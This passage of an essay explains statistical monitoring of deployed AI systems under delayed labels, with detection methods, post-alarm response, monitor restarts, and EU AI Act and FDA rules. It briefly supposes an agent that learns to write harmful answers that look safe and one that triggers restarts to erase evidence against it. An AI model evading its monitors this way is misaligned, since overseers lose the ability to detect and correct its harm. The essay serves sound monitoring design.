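It also combines the age, completeness and quality of the evidence into a score, and requires a score of at least 0.5. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.42 even when nothing had changed. The weights are the author's judgement, so the exact number means little. But a plan can reasonably include a date after which old labels no longer count as evidence that a system is safe.

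A proxy can come with a false-alarm guarantee if it meets a further condition. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which tracks a model's average loss, to cases where new labels are missing:

1. They train a second model on old labelled cases to estimate how large the first model's error will be on each input.
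2. They use other labelled cases to choose a cut-off for the estimate, so that most cases above it really have large errors.
3. In deployment, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and subtract the share of wrongly flagged cases found in step 2.
4. They raise an alarm when a lower confidence limit for the result exceeds an upper limit for its normal level by more than a set tolerance.

The method works if the second model ranks most of the bad cases above the good ones, even if it predicts errors poorly. In tests with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false.

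The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common, on average, than they were in the labelled data. If a new product makes many good answers look risky, the company can get more false alarms than planned. It is worse if an agent learns to write harmful answers that look safe, because the alarm may never go off even though the assumption and the guarantee still hold.

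A few labels that arrive quickly can therefore be more useful than a large volume of proxy data. If experts could judge just ten random answers a day without waiting for disputes, they would detect the rise to 5% in about 17 days instead of 32, with the same rate of false alarms. Comparing their labels with the proxy would also show whether the two still agree.

### After the alarm

The calculation counts harm only up to the alarm, but harm continues until somebody acts. If a manager takes two days to respond to the rise to 5%, the agent gives another 400 harmful answers, almost as many as before the alarm. The plan should therefore authorise someone to restrict the agent immediately, before anyone knows the cause, for example by requiring human approval for refunds.

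Restricting the agent also changes the data. Suppose its error rate has doubled for both routine requests (from 0.5% to 1%) and difficult ones (from 5.5% to 11%), raising its overall rate from 1% to 2%. If staff take over the difficult requests, the agent's overall rate returns to 1%, even though its error rate on routine requests is still twice what it was. The investigators should compare error rates within each type of request, and use the holdout and the grader's anchor cases to look for other causes.

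Different alarms can call for different responses. In his mortgage study, Xu has the team adjust the model's overall level when the number of early repayments differs from what the model predicted, but review the model when its scores no longer predict which loans will be repaid.

After the investigation, the staff must decide whether to restart the monitor. A restart makes sense after a confirmed fix, but routine restarts can make an alarm nearly impossible. Suppose the company updates the agent every night and resets the total each time. At an error rate of 2%, one day's 100 checks have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm. An agent that could trigger restarts, perhaps by requesting updates, could keep erasing the evidence against it.

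Xu avoids this by keeping old evidence when new monitoring begins. Each month, his rule starts a new interval estimate of how strongly repayments follow the model's scores and keeps updating all the earlier ones. If the true value never changes, all the intervals should contain it, so the rule raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. At the settings he uses, false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

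The rule detected a decline in April 2018 for a model that nobody had updated since 2015. The bet on the scores raised no alarm because it tested only whether the value had fallen below a fixed tolerance. The two results are compatible, and a reviewer would want to know both that a change occurred and that it stayed within the tolerance.

The support team can keep its old total running alongside any new one and record alarms that it can't explain. If false alarms occur every 100 days on average, the chance of three or more in a given month is about 0.4%. Three unexplained alarms in a month are therefore evidence of a real problem, even if each investigation found nothing.

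### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to monitor them after sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

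The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the relevant dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies in general, including Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
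| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72 already applies, but it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that start later, so it probably has little practical effect yet. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start will have to meet them only if their design changes significantly. A system that shifts its own inputs could become much less accurate without any change to its design.

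The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still gathering views on how to monitor medical AI. In September 2025, it asked for practical ways to measure how medical AI performs in real use and to manage "performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It also asked which metrics and timeframes people use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

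The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 also covers monitoring after deployment. MedTech Dive reports that the agency still plans to finalize it but has put the final version on its lower-priority list. Companies can also describe changes to a device in advance, along with performance requirements for those changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the FDA's 2025 guidance on such plans is nonbinding.

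Neither Article 72 nor the FDA's request sets a maximum false-alarm rate or detection delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* makes a similar criticism of banking rules, which require continuous checks on models without defining what evidence is adequate when outcomes arrive late. A provider could probably satisfy the wording of Article 72 with a plan that doesn't quantify the harm that occurs before an alarm.

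### The case for statistical guarantees in medicine

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring should come with explicit error rates. It cites a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. It also argues that current checks are too often occasional and manual, so clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after patients have been harmed.

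One proposal is to monitor the model rather than continually retrain it. Continual retraining needs frequent labels and makes it hard to establish which version made a mistake. The proposed plan first tests whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital sets in advance. A further step looks for the patients most affected.

The main objection is the time it takes to label cases. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it knows the old accuracy exactly, it needs about 250 labelled cases. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it needs about 2,500 cases chosen at random from all patients, or 250 chosen from that group. If experts spend ten minutes on each case, labelling 2,500 cases takes more than 400 hours.

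Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce and expensive, and propose labelling the most informative cases or using substitute labels such as billing codes. Substitute labels can become less reliable over time, so the hospital would still need some real ones. A small hospital may not be able to afford frequent tests for every group, but it could still report which declines it can detect and how long that would take, which costs much less than collecting more labels.

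An error rate for a single test is also not enough, since a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. The paper mentions methods that allow repeated checks, but leaves the trade-off between false alarms, delay and labelling costs mostly to future work. A reviewer needs to know the delay to judge how many patients a failure could harm.

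The paper's framework doesn't cover language models or the feedback they can create, but feedback is also a problem for the simpler models it does cover. Because successful treatment makes correct warnings look wrong, a hospital could have a monitor that meets every statistical requirement and still withdraw a model whose warnings were saving lives.
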